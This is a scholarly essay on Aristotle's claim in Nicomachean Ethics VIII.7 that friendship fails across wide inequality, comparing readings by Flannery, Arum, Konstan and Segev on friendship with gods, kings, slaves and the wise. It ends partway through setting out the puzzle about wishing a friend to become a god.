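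Putting gods beside lifeless things recalls Aristotle's remark in VIII.2 that it is absurd to wish wine well. Something similar might hold of a god, since friends wish each other good things and it is hard to see what good one could wish a being that already has everything. The *Magna Moralia* does not say this in the passage, but Aristotle comes close to it in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 (1244b). In the lines Flannery quotes, he argues that a god needs nothing, and so will not need a friend or have one. This argument cannot extend to kings. Aristotle thinks that the rich and powerful need friends more than anybody, as St. Thomas explains, because wealth is useless to a man with nobody to benefit, and because more people plot against a fortune the greater it is.

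The remark that we do not love Zeus is stranger than the remark that he does not love us. It may only be about what sounds natural in Greek, in which one speaks of honouring or fearing Zeus. If the author means it literally, he contradicts the rule in VIII.7 that the better party should receive more love than he gives. Under that rule a god would deserve more love than anyone else, but on this account he gets none.

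### Which explanation VIII.7 supports

These sources contain three explanations of why friendship with a god fails: the parties have no equality to start from, they cannot share a life, or the god does not love in return. Defenders of the strict reading can cite all three, but some fit VIII.7 better than others.

Aristotle does not mention unreturned love in the chapter, and it fits his examples poorly. A king can return a poor man's affection, and a wise man can return a fool's. Love is either returned or not, whereas Aristotle describes a friendship that survives many losses before it ends. In VIII.8, he cites mothers who love the children they have given up and seek no love in return. St. Thomas adds that the children could not return it, since they do not know who their mothers are. Mother and child may not be friends by the definition in VIII.2, but Aristotle would hardly have chosen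 them as his example if unreturned love had nothing to do with friendship.

Arum (2023), in *Aristotle on Political Friendship and Equality*, cites a passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* (1238b26–30) that raises a further difficulty for the argument from unreturned love. Aristotle says there that between superiors and inferiors reciprocal loving is either absent or present in a different way. Arum takes him to mean that the inferior owes the superior love and the superior owes none in return. If so, love is not fully returned in unequal friendships generally, including those that last, so the lack of a full return cannot be what ends friendship when the gap becomes too great.

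Aristotle does not mention a shared life in VIII.7 either, though he insists on it in VIII.5, and it does come in degrees. But friends for use may scarcely enjoy each other's company, and fellow soldiers are friends for the length of a campaign. If a great gap only made living together impossible, a poor man could still be a king's friend for use. In VIII.6 Aristotle even gives the powerful such friends, some for amusement and others for business. St. Thomas gives comedians as an example of the first sort, and a comedian at court spends far more time with the ruler than most of the ruler's equals do. Anyone who holds that a great gap ends all friendship has to say that these companions are not far enough below the ruler to count, or that Aristotle is using "friend" as people at court would.

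The remaining explanation is that the two people have no equality to start from, and it is the only one Aristotle states in the chapter. It covers his examples of gods, kings and the wise. It also explains why he can't draw an exact line where friendship ends, since people can be more or less close to equal. He supports it again in VIII.8, where he writes, in Ross's translation, that "equality and likeness are friendship".

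Taken alone, the explanation that friendship fails across a wide gap because friends must be nearly equal does little more than repeat that it fails. St. Thomas gives it some content by calling friendship a union, but when he describes the union that the gods do not have with us, he mentions conversation and living together. So the best-supported explanation seems to depend on the idea of a shared life, which not every kind of friendship requires. A strict reader who wants to exclude every kind has to treat the need for near-equality as basic, with no further reason behind it.

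### Equality between citizens

One way to test whether Aristotle treats equality in quantity as basic is to look at political friendship, the *philia* between citizens of the same city. Most of them never meet, and nobody expects them to be intimate. If equality in quantity matters even there, it cannot matter only because close companions need it.

Arum argues that it does matter there. In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.9–10 Aristotle pairs each form of government with a family relationship. Monarchy resembles the tie between father and son, aristocracy that between husband and wife, and a polity, in which citizens with some property take turns ruling, that between brothers. He then says political friendship is of the equal kind. Citizens take turns to share benefits and burdens equally, whereas a god rules to confer benefits. On Arum's account, Aristotle treats friendship between equals as the primary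 case, just as he does virtue friendship among the three kinds, and unequal friendship as friendship in a derivative sense.

Other scholars find this so unlike the rest of Aristotle that they doubt he wrote it. Arum reports that Michael Pakaluk sees a belief in basic human equality in the *Eudemian Ethics* that does not belong in the *Nicomachean*, and suggests that the two works have different authors. Malcolm Schofield also considers this possible, though he allows that Aristotle may have written for two audiences. Schofield thinks the *Eudemian* argument rests on little more than a pun, since *politikē*, "political", can also suggest *politeia*, the Greek name for a polity. He adds that Aristotle does not raise questions of equality or hierarchy where he mentions political friendship in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

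Arum has a good answer to that last claim. *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.11 is plainly about political friendship, though it doesn't use the phrase. Aristotle makes the same comparisons there between governments and families, and says that where ruler and ruled have nothing in common, there is no friendship. He finds little friendship in a tyranny and more in a democracy, because the citizens of a democracy are equal and have much in common. In *Politics* IV.11, which Arum also cites, he says that a city with rich and poor but no strong middle class consists of masters and slaves. The poor envy the rich, the rich despise the poor, and enemies, he says, do not want to share even a road.

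In both ethical works, Aristotle seems to extend his preference for quantitative equality well beyond close companions. This partly supports the strict reading. But he allows a slight degree of friendship even under a tyranny, and he says good kings have a friendship with their subjects, which suggests that friendship weakens as inequality grows. He also allows for unequal political friendships. Arum mentions the cobbler and his customers in *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.1, whose friendship depends on proportion, and a *Eudemian* passage on kings and their harpists, where disputes should be settled by what is proportionate. Quantitative equality seems more like a feature of the best political friendship than a requirement for any political friendship.

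The evidence is thin in any case. Lockwood (2020) argues in *ὁμόνοια* (Greek for "like-mindedness") that Aristotle says almost nothing about political friendship and instead develops the idea of like-mindedness. If Lockwood is right, Arum and his opponents base much of their argument on a few sentences.

The case of slaves is closer to the problem in VIII.7. In VIII.11 Aristotle denies that a master can be friends with his slave as a slave, because the two have nothing in common. But Arum notes that in *Politics* I.6 Aristotle says natural slaves and their masters have a friendship. Arum thinks Aristotle abandoned the position in the *Politics*, while many scholars simply find the two passages inconsistent.

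Aristotle's remarks about the gods show the same conflict, which is the main objection to the strict reading. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.12 he speaks of the friendship of human beings for gods, and in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10 he likens a father's friendship for his son to a god's for a human being. If he meant these remarks literally, some kind of friendship survives the widest gap he mentions.

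## The reading on which a bond survives although the two are not friends

Flannery argues that Aristotle can speak of friendship between gods and human beings without contradicting VIII.7, because having a friendship with someone differs from being his friend.

### The passages on gods, fathers and kings

Aristotle's remark in VIII.12 (1162a4–5) about friendship for the gods comes in a discussion of families. He mentions the gods to explain how children relate to their parents, which would be odd if he thought friendship for a god was impossible.

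In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10 (1242a31–35) Aristotle makes the comparison starting from the god, and adds the tie between benefactor and beneficiary. Flannery points out that Aristotle writes of human friendship towards gods in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.12 and of a god's friendship towards a human being in the *Eudemian* passage, so together the two passages describe a friendship that runs both ways. Flannery has to combine two treatises to reach this reading.

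The good king of VIII.11 (1161a11–14) is a benefactor of the same sort. In the translation published as *Corresponding forms of friendship and justice*, his friendship with his subjects depends on "his greatness as a benefactor". Aristotle traces Homer's title for Agamemnon, "shepherd of the people", to this kind of care. A father does even more for his children, since he gives them their upbringing and their existence, which people think the greatest good. Aristotle says much the same of ancestors, and that this is why we honour them.

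In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.3, Aristotle introduces friendship of superiority with the example of a god, who is superior in virtue to a human being. He then turns to rulers and subjects, fathers and sons, and benefactors and the people they help. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7, he uses the same pair, god and human being, to show where friendship becomes impossible.

### Friendship without friends

Flannery finds the solution at the beginning of *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4. After dividing friendships into equal and unequal ones, Aristotle comments (1239a4–5): "Both are friendships; those who are friends, however, are friends according to equality." The older Oxford translation, in *The Works of Aristotle* (1915), and Kenny's translation give the same sense, so the distinction does not depend on one translator's wording. The Greek terms are *philia* (friendship) and *philoi* (friends), and Flannery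 concludes that there can be *philia* where there are no *philoi*.

Aristotle says it would be absurd for a grown man to be a child's friend, although they love each other. A little later he concludes that two people can love each other without being friends. English speakers make a similar distinction when they say that a man adores his three-year-old granddaughter but would not list her among his friends.

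The distinction removes the contradiction between VIII.7 and VIII.12. When the gap is very wide, people "are no longer friends" (*philoi*), but human beings can still have *philia* for gods. The distinction also removes a contradiction inside the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle denies in VII.12 that a god will have a friend but speaks in VII.10 of a god's friendship for human beings. This supports Flannery's reading, because he finds the distinction in the *Eudemian Ethics* and needs it to make sense of that treatise, not merely to reconcile it with the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

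He illustrates the idea with the shepherd, who may have a certain friendship with his sheep although they are not his friends. Aristotle compares the king's care to the shepherd's but does not say that the shepherd and the sheep have a friendship. Later in the same chapter, he denies that a master can be friends with his slave insofar as he is a slave, and he appears to deny friendship with a horse or an ox as well.

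Lockwood (2024), in *Non-human animals in the Nicomachean and Eudemian Ethics*, doubts that Aristotle means this as a general denial. The Greek does not make clear whether he is denying friendship with the animals, justice towards them, or both, and Lockwood thinks he is most plausibly denying that an owner can wrong his own property. Aristotle says next that one can be friends with a slave as a human being. Lockwood also cites Aristotle's comparison of a good king to a shepherd as evidence against a general denial. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own profit, but Aristotle's good king looks after his subjects for their sake. The comparison fits the care a superior gives better than what he gets back, since a sheep cannot honour its shepherd as subjects honour a king.

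Another passage in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4 probably supports Flannery better than the shepherd does. Aristotle says (1239a17–19) that when the difference is excessive, even the inferiors do not claim that the superior should return their love, or return it equally, and he asks us to imagine someone making that claim on a god. The notes in *The Works of Aristotle* list these lines as the counterpart of the lines on gods and kings in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7. There the inferiors do not expect to be friends, whereas in the *Eudemian* version they give up only the claim to have their love returned, or returned in full, and Aristotle does not add that the relationship ceases. If he is making the same point in both places, he is talking in VIII.7 about what the lesser party can ask for, and may not mean that nothing is left between the two.

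### How much a god gives back

Readers who accept that some bond survives still disagree about whether a god takes any part in it. In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.3 Aristotle says it would be ridiculous to complain about a god's love. The complaint in Kenny's translation is that the god does not return love "in the same way as he is loved", and in *The Works of Aristotle* it is that the love returned is not equal to the love given. On either wording, the person complaining wants a better return, so the god may already be giving him something.

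In four places, however, Aristotle leaves open whether the superior returns some love or none. He says that in unequal friendships the return of love is missing or takes a different form, and that a ruler's part is to receive love and not to give it, or to give it in another way. In the next chapter he says that superiors ought to love less or not at all, and that people far below a superior do not claim to be loved back, or not equally.

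The Greek text is also in poor condition. St. George Stock, who wrote the introduction to the 1915 volume, says that a translator has to guess at the meaning of much of the treatise. The "ought" in the statement that a superior ought to love less is a scholar's correction. Translators give opposite meanings to another sentence, which might have shown whether a superior's love is of a different sort. In *The Works of Aristotle*, a self-sufficient man's pleasure in his child differs from a needy man's pleasure in what he gains, but in Kenny's translation the two do not differ.

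Flannery thinks that the god does take part, knowingly giving human beings life, happiness and knowledge. The obvious objection comes from *Metaphysics* XII.9, where Aristotle's god thinks only about thinking and seems to pay no attention to us. Flannery replies that few texts support this reading and many count against it. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8, Aristotle says that if the gods care about human affairs, as they seem to, they would reasonably reward the people who most love and honour the intellect. In *Metaphysics* I.2, he says that a god's knowledge is knowledge of first principles, which a god would not jealously keep from us. Flannery adopts Aquinas's proposal that god knows everything else by knowing himself.

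This position is coherent, but the evidence for it is mixed. Aristotle's remark about the gods' rewards begins with "if", and he may be relying on what most people believe. Aquinas's proposal makes the texts agree, but it is an inference. Flannery acknowledges that one could instead say that Aristotle was inconsistent or changed his mind.

In *Aristotle on the Proper Attitude Toward True Divinity*, Segev (2020) says that Aristotle never states directly how we should relate to the true gods, by which Segev means those of Aristotle's metaphysics, such as the prime mover. But he finds that Aristotle does speak of a friendship between human beings and these gods that the gods do not reciprocate. In his book on Aristotle and religion, Segev argues that Aristotle rejected the content of traditional religion but thought the religion itself politically necessary, because it prepares people for first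 philosophy, whose objects are the beings that deserve to be called gods. On this account, the philosopher has no reason to hope for something in return, as a worshipper of Zeus does.

Segev uses the magnanimous person to explain the human side of the friendship. In the *Eudemian Ethics* this is someone who deserves great goods and knows it. He cares about few things, looks down on what most people prize, and values one good man's opinion over a crowd's. Segev takes him to be a philosopher who thinks little of human affairs and devotes his life to the divine. On this reading, magnanimity is close to humility, and Segev compares it with the "lowliness of spirit" praised by the medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides. He also considers the objection that total devotion to a god would be unnatural because living things naturally try to preserve themselves and their species, and argues that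 such devotion is compatible with Aristotle's belief that nature works towards ends.

The magnanimous man's low opinion of ordinary concerns fits this account, but his love of honour is harder to reconcile with it. In *The Works of Aristotle* he cares nothing for life or wealth in comparison with honour, and it pains him when people refuse to honour him. A god who gives nothing back cannot honour him. Other passages support the account better. According to Stock, the *Eudemian Ethics* judges how much wealth, or how many friends, a man should have by what most helps him to contemplate god. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, which Flannery quotes, Aristotle tells us to "strain every nerve" to live by the best thing in us, the intellect, which he calls divine.

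Aristotle clearly recommended devotion to the divine, but he gives much less evidence that he regarded this devotion as friendship. The main evidence in the *Nicomachean Ethics* is in VIII.12, where he likens it to children's friendship for their parents, who normally love them back. Segev could answer that Aristotle is comparing only the attitudes of the children and the worshippers. That is true, since Aristotle says nothing in that sentence about how parents or gods feel.

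### Whether unreturned love is friendship

In both works, Aristotle requires the affection in a friendship to be mutual and known to each party. By that definition, the devoted philosopher is only his god's well-wisher.

*Aristotle on Love and Friendship* (Konstan, 2008) distinguishes two uses of *philia* in Aristotle. It can mean loving someone, which the *Rhetoric* defines as wishing another person what one thinks good, for that person's sake, and doing what one can to bring it about. It can also mean a relationship in which two people love each other in this way. Latin has separate words for these, *amor* and *amicitia*, but Greek speakers relied on context. Aristotle usually means the mutual kind, but Konstan cites a mother's love for her infant as an exception.

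Konstan's distinction almost removes the conflict between VIII.7 and VIII.12 without any help from the *Eudemian Ethics*, because it allows human beings to love the gods without being friends with them. This solution is simpler than Flannery's and suits Segev's reading well. But the two solutions differ, since for Konstan people who knowingly love each other are friends, whereas the grown man and the child in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4 love each other but are not friends.

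Aristotle also thought well of unreturned love. In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4, where he again says that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved, he asks whether a friend would rather know the person he loves or be known by him, if he had to choose. Aristotle answers that he would rather know him, because wanting to be known is somewhat selfish. That is why we praise people who go on loving the dead, who do not know them. Such love is closer to devotion to a god than is the love of the mothers in VIII.8, whose children might one day find out who they are. But most of the dead whom we love once loved us, whereas on Segev's account the gods never did.

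A god who returns nothing cannot have a friendship with us as VIII.2 defines it. Flannery's version, in which the god returns our love, has the opposite problem. If a god knowingly benefits human beings and wishes them well, and they know this and love him, then they seem to meet all the conditions in VIII.2. They ought to be friends, which Aristotle denies in VIII.7. Flannery can avoid this only by adding equality to the conditions for being friends. Aristotle adds it in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4, where mutual love does not make the man and the child friends, but VIII.2 has no such condition.

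### Carrying the distinction into the *Nicomachean Ethics*

Whether Flannery can use the *Eudemian* distinction to interpret VIII.7 depends on whether Aristotle draws the line between friends and other people in the same place in both works, and he does not quite do so.

| Pair | Friendship, *Eudemian* | Friends, *Eudemian* | Friendship, *Nicomachean* | Friends, *Nicomachean* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
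| Two equals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Father and son | Yes (VII.3, VII.10) | No, because unequal (VII.4) | Yes (VIII.7) | Yes, if love follows worth (VIII.8) |
| King and subject | Yes (VII.3) | No, because unequal (VII.4) | Yes (VIII.11) | Not if the subject is far below him (VIII.7) |
| God and human being | Yes (VII.3, VII.10) | No (VII.4, VII.12) | Yes (VIII.12) | No (VIII.7) |

Aristotle treats the gods the same way in both works, but not fathers and sons. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, any inequality prevents two people from being friends, though people may disagree about whether a small difference counts. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.8, unequal people can be friends, and Kim accordingly speaks of "friends of unequal standing". If we read *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4 straight into *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7, we have to conclude that father and son were never friends, and then Aristotle's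 rule of proportional affection has nothing to apply to.

The difference may come from the egalitarian outlook that Pakaluk (2009), in *The egalitarianism of the Eudemian Ethics*, detects in that work's language and exposition. A rule that only equals are friends would suit that outlook. If the rule belongs to a view of friendship found only in that treatise, a reader of the *Nicomachean Ethics* should hesitate to borrow it.

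Lockwood's comparison of the two works suggests the same caution. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle relates every kind of friendship to a primary case, which lets him include the tie between people and tame animals. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls the lesser kinds friendships only because they resemble the best one. Lockwood thinks the two works are consistent and differ in emphasis. Even so, the *Eudemian Ethics* leaves more room for a friendship whose parties are not friends.

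The authorship of the *Eudemian Ethics* matters here too, though it does not count only against Flannery. Stock accepted the view, common in his time, that Aristotle's pupil Eudemus wrote it. He notes that Aspasius, a second-century AD commentator, cites Eudemus and Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor at the Lyceum, on friendships of superiority when explaining VIII.8. Stock also thought that Eudemus often stated openly what Aristotle had left implicit. If he was right on both points, the sentence in VII.4 would be a pupil's explanation of what Aristotle taught, and worth taking seriously. If Kenny is right about the treatise, the sentence is Aristotle's own, but Aristotle need not have used his terms in the same way in both treatises.

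### What VIII.7 denies

Flannery ends by saying that an Aristotelian cannot consider himself a friend of God "in the sense of a companion", but can say that a relationship of friendship exists between them. Earlier he says that in VIII.7 Aristotle denies any friendship according to equality. Denying companionship is different from denying friendship according to equality, since a father and son who live together and enjoy each other's company are companions but not equals.

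Aristotle's remark that friendship survives many losses fits companionship better than strict equality. Any loss would end strict equality, whereas companionship can weaken gradually, and moderately unequal friends still have it. But the gaps in wealth that support the strict reading count against this one. If Aristotle denied only that very unequal people can be companions, a poor man and an enormously rich one could remain friends because they are useful to each other.

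The order of the chapter presents another difficulty. Aristotle states the limit after describing friendship of superiority, and he appears to be limiting that friendship. But the friendship that Flannery finds in VIII.11 has no such limit. It depends on the size of the benefits, and Aristotle ranks a father's friendship above a king's because a father gives more. Widening the gap would therefore make the friendship stronger, and a god, who gives most of all, should have the greatest friendship of this kind.

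The best version of this reading therefore has to separate two relationships that Aristotle calls by the same name. A father and his grown son can love each other in proportion to worth, reach a kind of equality, and be friends. A god and a human being cannot reach that equality, but the god can still give and the human being can honour him as best he can, which is all that Aristotle asks in VIII.14. This version keeps the rule of proportion and reads VIII.12 in its natural sense. To do this, it changes the *Eudemian* distinction by allowing unequal people to be friends until the gap becomes too wide.

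The wording of VIII.7 allows this reading but does not require it. In the Greek, Aristotle does not say what ceases when one party is as distant as a god. In the version Flannery quotes, the sentence begins with the question of how long *friends* can remain friends, so Aristotle may mean only that they can no longer be friends. He does not suggest in VIII.7 that another bond takes over, and someone who read only that chapter would probably conclude that none does.

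Aquinas's reply about charity (*De caritate*, a.2, ad 15) suggests a different answer to VIII.7, that the gap closes only if the lower party is raised. In his account, grace raises a man so far that he "becomes God", and Aquinas cites the First Letter of John, which says that the Father's love has made us his sons. Flannery thinks that without this help human beings would be in the position Aristotle describes, able to fear and honour a god but not to talk to him as a friend. He adds that the raised human being still owes God reverence, so a Christian has both relationships at once.

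## What kind of gap ends a friendship, and where the limit falls

Both readings agree that a wide enough gap ends something between two people, but Aristotle says little about what kind of gap does this. His list of gaps in VIII.7 ends with "anything else", so any difference will apparently do if it is large enough. Yet the gods are the only ones he describes in that chapter as surpassing us in all good things. Someone who is inferior in one respect may make up for it in another, but a human being has nothing that could offset a god's superiority.

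### Gods, kings and the wise

Friends who differ often make up the difference by exchange, as when a witty man amuses a rich one who feeds him. A human being cannot do this with a god, who already has far more of every good the human could offer.

It is harder to say what separates a king from the people below him. In *Book 8* Aristotle calls the people who do not expect a king's friendship "very much their inferiors", but he does not say in what respect. Fortier's *Aristotle on Social Friendships* (1971), a restatement of Aristotle that follows Aquinas closely, takes the point to be that kings do not keep company with beggars. On that view the gap is one of rank and wealth, and the beggar might still be wiser or braver than the king. But in VIII.10 Aristotle says that nobody is a king unless he has enough for himself and surpasses his subjects in all good things. A king of that sort is a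 lesser version of the god, so the two examples show the same kind of gap at different sizes, though Fortier's reading fits most actual kings better.

The last pair is worthless people and "the best or wisest". The Greek phrase for the worthless literally means "worth nothing", and it contains the adjective from which *axia* comes. If the phrase is taken literally, the rule of proportion breaks down, since a person of no worth deserves no love at all. In IX.4 Aristotle says that an utterly bad man has nothing lovable in him and feels no affection even for himself. Nobody could love such a man for his character, so his distance from the wise would hardly be the obstacle. Aristotle probably means something looser, closer to the "people of no consideration" in the translation published as *Book VIII*.

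A gap in character does not rule out every kind of friendship either. In VIII.4 Aristotle says that good men can be friends with bad ones for pleasure or profit. Fortier therefore goes too far when he says the example shows that the virtuous and the vicious do not mix. It shows only that a worthless man cannot expect a wise one to love him for his character.

Aristotle's advice about a friend who turns bad also suggests that the size of the gap is not the only thing that matters. In IX.3 he says that we cannot love such a friend as he now is, because only what is good is lovable. But he says we should break off at once only if the friend is incurable. While the friend can still reform, we should help him recover his character, even more than his money. So if two friends had fallen equally far, Aristotle would keep the one who could recover.

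### Power without virtue

Aristotle says in VIII.6 (1158a33–36) that a good man does not become the friend of someone above him in power unless that person also surpasses him in virtue, because otherwise nothing equalises them. This explains why powerful people keep separate friends for amusement and for business, when one would expect a good man, who is both pleasant and useful, to suit them.

Suppose an honest secretary serves a less honest governor. The secretary can defer to the governor's office, but if he loves people for their character, he has no reason to love the governor more than the governor loves him. By that standard the governor should love the secretary more, but he is unlikely to think so. If the governor is the better man as well as the more powerful one, the secretary can love him more, and both can understand the reason.

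Translators disagree about which friend must be superior in virtue when one has a higher station. In *Book 8*, the friend in the higher position must be "superior in virtue too". In the *Book 8* headed *Friendship or Love*, the good man befriends someone of higher station only if that person "allows himself inferior in virtue", so that his inferiority in virtue is proportional to his superiority in station. The Greek allows both readings because the verb has no stated subject. St. Thomas, in *Book VIII*, in effect accepts either arrangement. The powerful man may be the better of the two, or he may defer to the good man's virtue as the good man defers to his power. St. Thomas thinks both are unusual, because men tend to consider themselves better the more power and wealth they have.

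| The powerful man is | If he must be the better man | If he must admit he is worse | St. Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the good man | Friendship possible | No provision for this case | Friendship possible |
| Worse, and defers to him | No friendship | Friendship possible | Friendship possible |
| Worse, and does not defer | No friendship | No friendship | No friendship |

The version in which the powerful man must be the better man is probably right. Aristotle's word "also" makes most sense if the man who is ahead in power has to be ahead in virtue as well, and this agrees with VIII.7, where the better friend deserves more love. The other version does fit the context, since Aristotle is still discussing equal friends, and two people who each excel in one respect are equal in a way.

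Power and worth cause different problems. Greater worth gives the other person a reason to love more, and it ends a friendship only when the gap is very wide. Greater power gives a good man no such reason, so it can keep him from being friends with even a minor official. A poor but good man may therefore fail to be a king's friend because the king is no better than he is, whatever the size of the gap in power. This problem does not arise in friendships based on usefulness, because power makes a friend more useful and so counts as worth.

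For the two men's advantages to cancel out, someone has to weigh power against virtue, and Aristotle doubts elsewhere that people can weigh such unlike goods. In *Politics* III.12 he considers the suggestion that any superiority, even in height, gives a man a claim to office. He answers that the best flute should go to the best player, however plain or low-born. If height counted for something against virtue, some amount of height would equal some amount of virtue, and every good would be measurable against every other, which he takes to be impossible. The objection is not decisive here, because he is discussing public office, and in the next chapter he lets wealth, birth and virtue compete for it. But it makes the ratio in *Friendship or Love* look optimistic, since nobody could say how much honesty makes up for the command of a province.

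### A god among men

In *Politics* III.13 (1284a3–11), Aristotle comes close to asking whether one human being could be beyond the limit in relation to all others. He imagines a man, or a few men, so outstanding in virtue that everyone else's virtue and political ability cannot compare. Such a man is no longer part of the city, and the others would do him an injustice by treating him as their equal. Aristotle says we may regard him as a god among men.

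Aristotle says that law is for people who are equal in birth and ability, so it does not apply to this man, who is a law himself. Anyone who tried to legislate for him would get the reply that the lions gave in a fable of Antisthenes when the hares demanded equality for all. Some Greek cities practised ostracism, banishing men for a time because they had become too powerful, and in the myth the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he would have been too much for the rest of the crew. Aristotle finds a kind of political justice in banishing a man for an excess of wealth, popularity or strength, but he thinks nobody would propose banishing one for outstanding virtue. Nor could the others rule such a man, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that they should gladly obey him as king for life.

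Aristotle does not mention friendship in this passage, but the case seems to fall under VIII.7. If nobody else's virtue can compare with this man's, there is no ratio by which the others could proportion their love. A strict reader can therefore say that a human being could cross the limit, at least in theory. Someone who thinks a bond survives can point out that the man becomes a king, and that a good king, whom Aristotle compares to a shepherd, has a benefactor's friendship with his subjects.

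Unlike a god, this man would still need friends. In IX.9 Aristotle argues that even a supremely happy person needs them, because human beings are social by nature and nobody would choose to have every good thing alone. Such a person also needs friends who are good, since he takes pleasure in watching their good actions. The outstanding man would therefore find nobody fit to be his friend unless there were several men like him, which Aristotle allows.

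Most people who cross the limit do so only in relation to a particular person. For example, the abler of the two boyhood friends in IX.3 may have plenty of equals elsewhere. Aristotle says there that friendship is perhaps impossible whenever one friend becomes much better than the other, and that this is clearest when the gap is wide.

### The master and the slave

In VIII.11 (1161a32–b8), Aristotle says friendship fails between master and slave because there is "nothing common between the two parties", a reason that does not depend on how far apart they are. He compares them with a craftsman and his tool, and with the soul and the body. In each pair, one uses the other, and the other benefits. A slave, he says, is a living tool and a tool is a lifeless slave. Yet the slave is also a human being, and the master can be friends with him as a human being, because some justice seems to exist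 between any human being and anyone else who can share in law or make an agreement.

Aristotle says that a master cannot be friends with his slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a man. The two men are equally far apart in both cases, and Aristotle reaches different answers because he considers the slave in different respects. The slave may be cleverer than his master, but as a slave he still has nothing in common with him. In VIII.7, by contrast, Aristotle does not suggest that a king and a man far below him could be friends if they thought of each other differently. Nor does he explain how a master could be friends with a man while using him as a tool, and it is hard to see how that would be possible.

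The test in VIII.11 is whether two people are able to share in law and agreement, which, unlike the limit in VIII.7, does not depend on the size of the gap between them. A king and a beggar can share in law, and so can a wise man and a fool, so each pair has some basis for friendship. The outstanding man in the *Politics* is a harder case. He does not live under the same law as other people, but he is presumably able to, and VIII.11 requires only the ability. A god who could not be party to an agreement would fail the test. Aristotle gives some reason to think the gods could not be in X.8, where he says it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. Friendship with a god would then be impossible because the two would have nothing in common, whatever the size of the gap.

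### Why nobody can fix the limit exactly

Aristotle says that nobody can define exactly how unequal two people can be and still be friends. Rackham's translation has the gap "widening", but his note gives the literal sense, that friendship remains "though many things are taken away". He takes this as an allusion to the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. Tradition credits the paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, a contemporary of Aristotle who wrote bitterly against him, so Aristotle could well have known it.

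The sorites paradox starts from two statements that seem true: ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. If we take away one grain 9,999 times, we have to call the last grain a heap. Likewise, two equals can be friends, and seemingly, widening the gap between friends by a tiny amount never ends the friendship. By this reasoning, no gap can end a friendship, and a human being can be friends with a god.

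Aristotle holds that equals can be friends and that a large enough gap ends a friendship, so he has to reject the claim that a tiny widening of the gap never matters. He could say that one small step does end the friendship, though nobody can tell which, or that each step weakens it a little until too little is left to count as friendship. His remarks about political friendship, which shrinks as a government gets worse and almost disappears under a tyrant, fit the second answer better, but he does not discuss the question.

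St. Thomas finds no paradox in the passage. He takes Aristotle to mean that one friend can lack many qualities that the other has, and that it is enough to know this in general. Fortier, following him, adds that the margin is "considerable". On this reading the gap widens as one friend lacks more qualities, whereas on Rackham's it can also widen by small amounts in a single respect, such as wealth. The words "taken away" slightly favour Rackham, because one dismantles a heap by taking things away from it. But Aristotle never mentions a heap, and in the next clause he speaks of distance instead. He may have had the paradox in mind, but his point about the limit does not depend on it.

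An inexact limit can still have clear cases on both sides. In IX.10 Aristotle says that ten people do not make a city and that a hundred thousand are no longer one. He suggests that the right size may be any number between certain limits. Nobody can say exactly how many people it takes to make a city, but ten are clearly too few. In the same way, a father and his grown son are clearly within the limit of friendship, and a god and a human being are clearly outside it. Careful people might disagree about pairs in between, such as a king and a prosperous farmer.

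Aristotle gives no exact limit, but this does not mean he failed to find one. In IX.2 he says that discussions of feelings and actions can be only as definite as their subject. In the earlier example of the teacher and pupil, the limit depended on the minimum of affection we chose, and friendship itself gives us no reason to prefer one minimum to another. Gaps also differ in kind. Even if we knew how large a difference in wealth or in virtue could separate friends, we could not add the two together without a common measure, and *Politics* III.12 gives us reason to doubt that there is one.

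### Whether the gods differ in degree or in kind

In VIII.7 Aristotle seems to place gods and kings on a single scale of distance, with the gods at the far end and kings some way along it. He says the failure of friendship is "most manifest" with the gods and "also clear" with kings, and he gives a god as an example of someone "removed to a great distance". The man in *Politics* III.13 fits this scale too, because his virtue alone brings him close to a god.

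Other passages suggest that a god is a different kind of being. In *Politics* I.2, Aristotle says that anyone who cannot live in society, or is so self-sufficient that he does not need to, must be "either a beast or a god". The god is outside the city because he needs nothing from it, not because he has more virtue than the citizens. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1, Aristotle mentions the saying that people become gods through an excess of virtue, but adds that a god has no more virtue than a beast does, because a god's state is higher than virtue. If so, a man could keep improving without ever becoming a god. St. Thomas agrees, identifying these gods with beings that exist apart from matter.

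Aristotle need not choose between a difference of degree and a difference of kind. In VIII.1 he criticises people who think that because friendship has degrees, it must be of only one kind. "Things that differ in kind may differ also in degree," he says. St. Thomas explains that we can compare different things if they belong to the same broader class, as when we say that white has more colour than black. We can also compare them by analogy, as when we call a substance, such as a man, more excellent than an accident, such as his paleness. A god could therefore have more good than a king and still be a different kind of being.

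Whether the gods differ from us in degree as well as in kind matters to Aristotle's argument, because he uses them as evidence that friendship depends more on equality of amount than on proportion. If they differ only in kind, their example shows that friendship cannot cross a difference of nature, but not how much wealth or virtue can separate two human beings. His only evidence would then be the kings and the wise, and in their case he reports only what people expect. The argument works much better if the gods are also far along a scale that includes kings and ordinary people. VIII.7 makes most sense on that assumption, whatever else Aristotle believed about the gods.

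Whether the gods differ from humans in degree or in kind also affects whether the two could ever become friends. A fool could come nearer to a wise man by growing wise, and a subject could come nearer to a king by rising in rank. If the gods differ only in degree, a human who became good enough could eventually become their friend, but if they differ in kind, he would have to stop being human first.

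## Whether a friend would wish a friend to become a god

The puzzle that closes VIII.7 (1159a5–12) is about a man who does stop being human and becomes a god. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A friend wishes his friend the greatest goods.
2. Being a god is one of the greatest goods.
3. If my friend became a god, he would no longer be my friend.
4. A friend is a good thing to have.
5. So if I wish my friend the greatest goods, I wish away one of my own.

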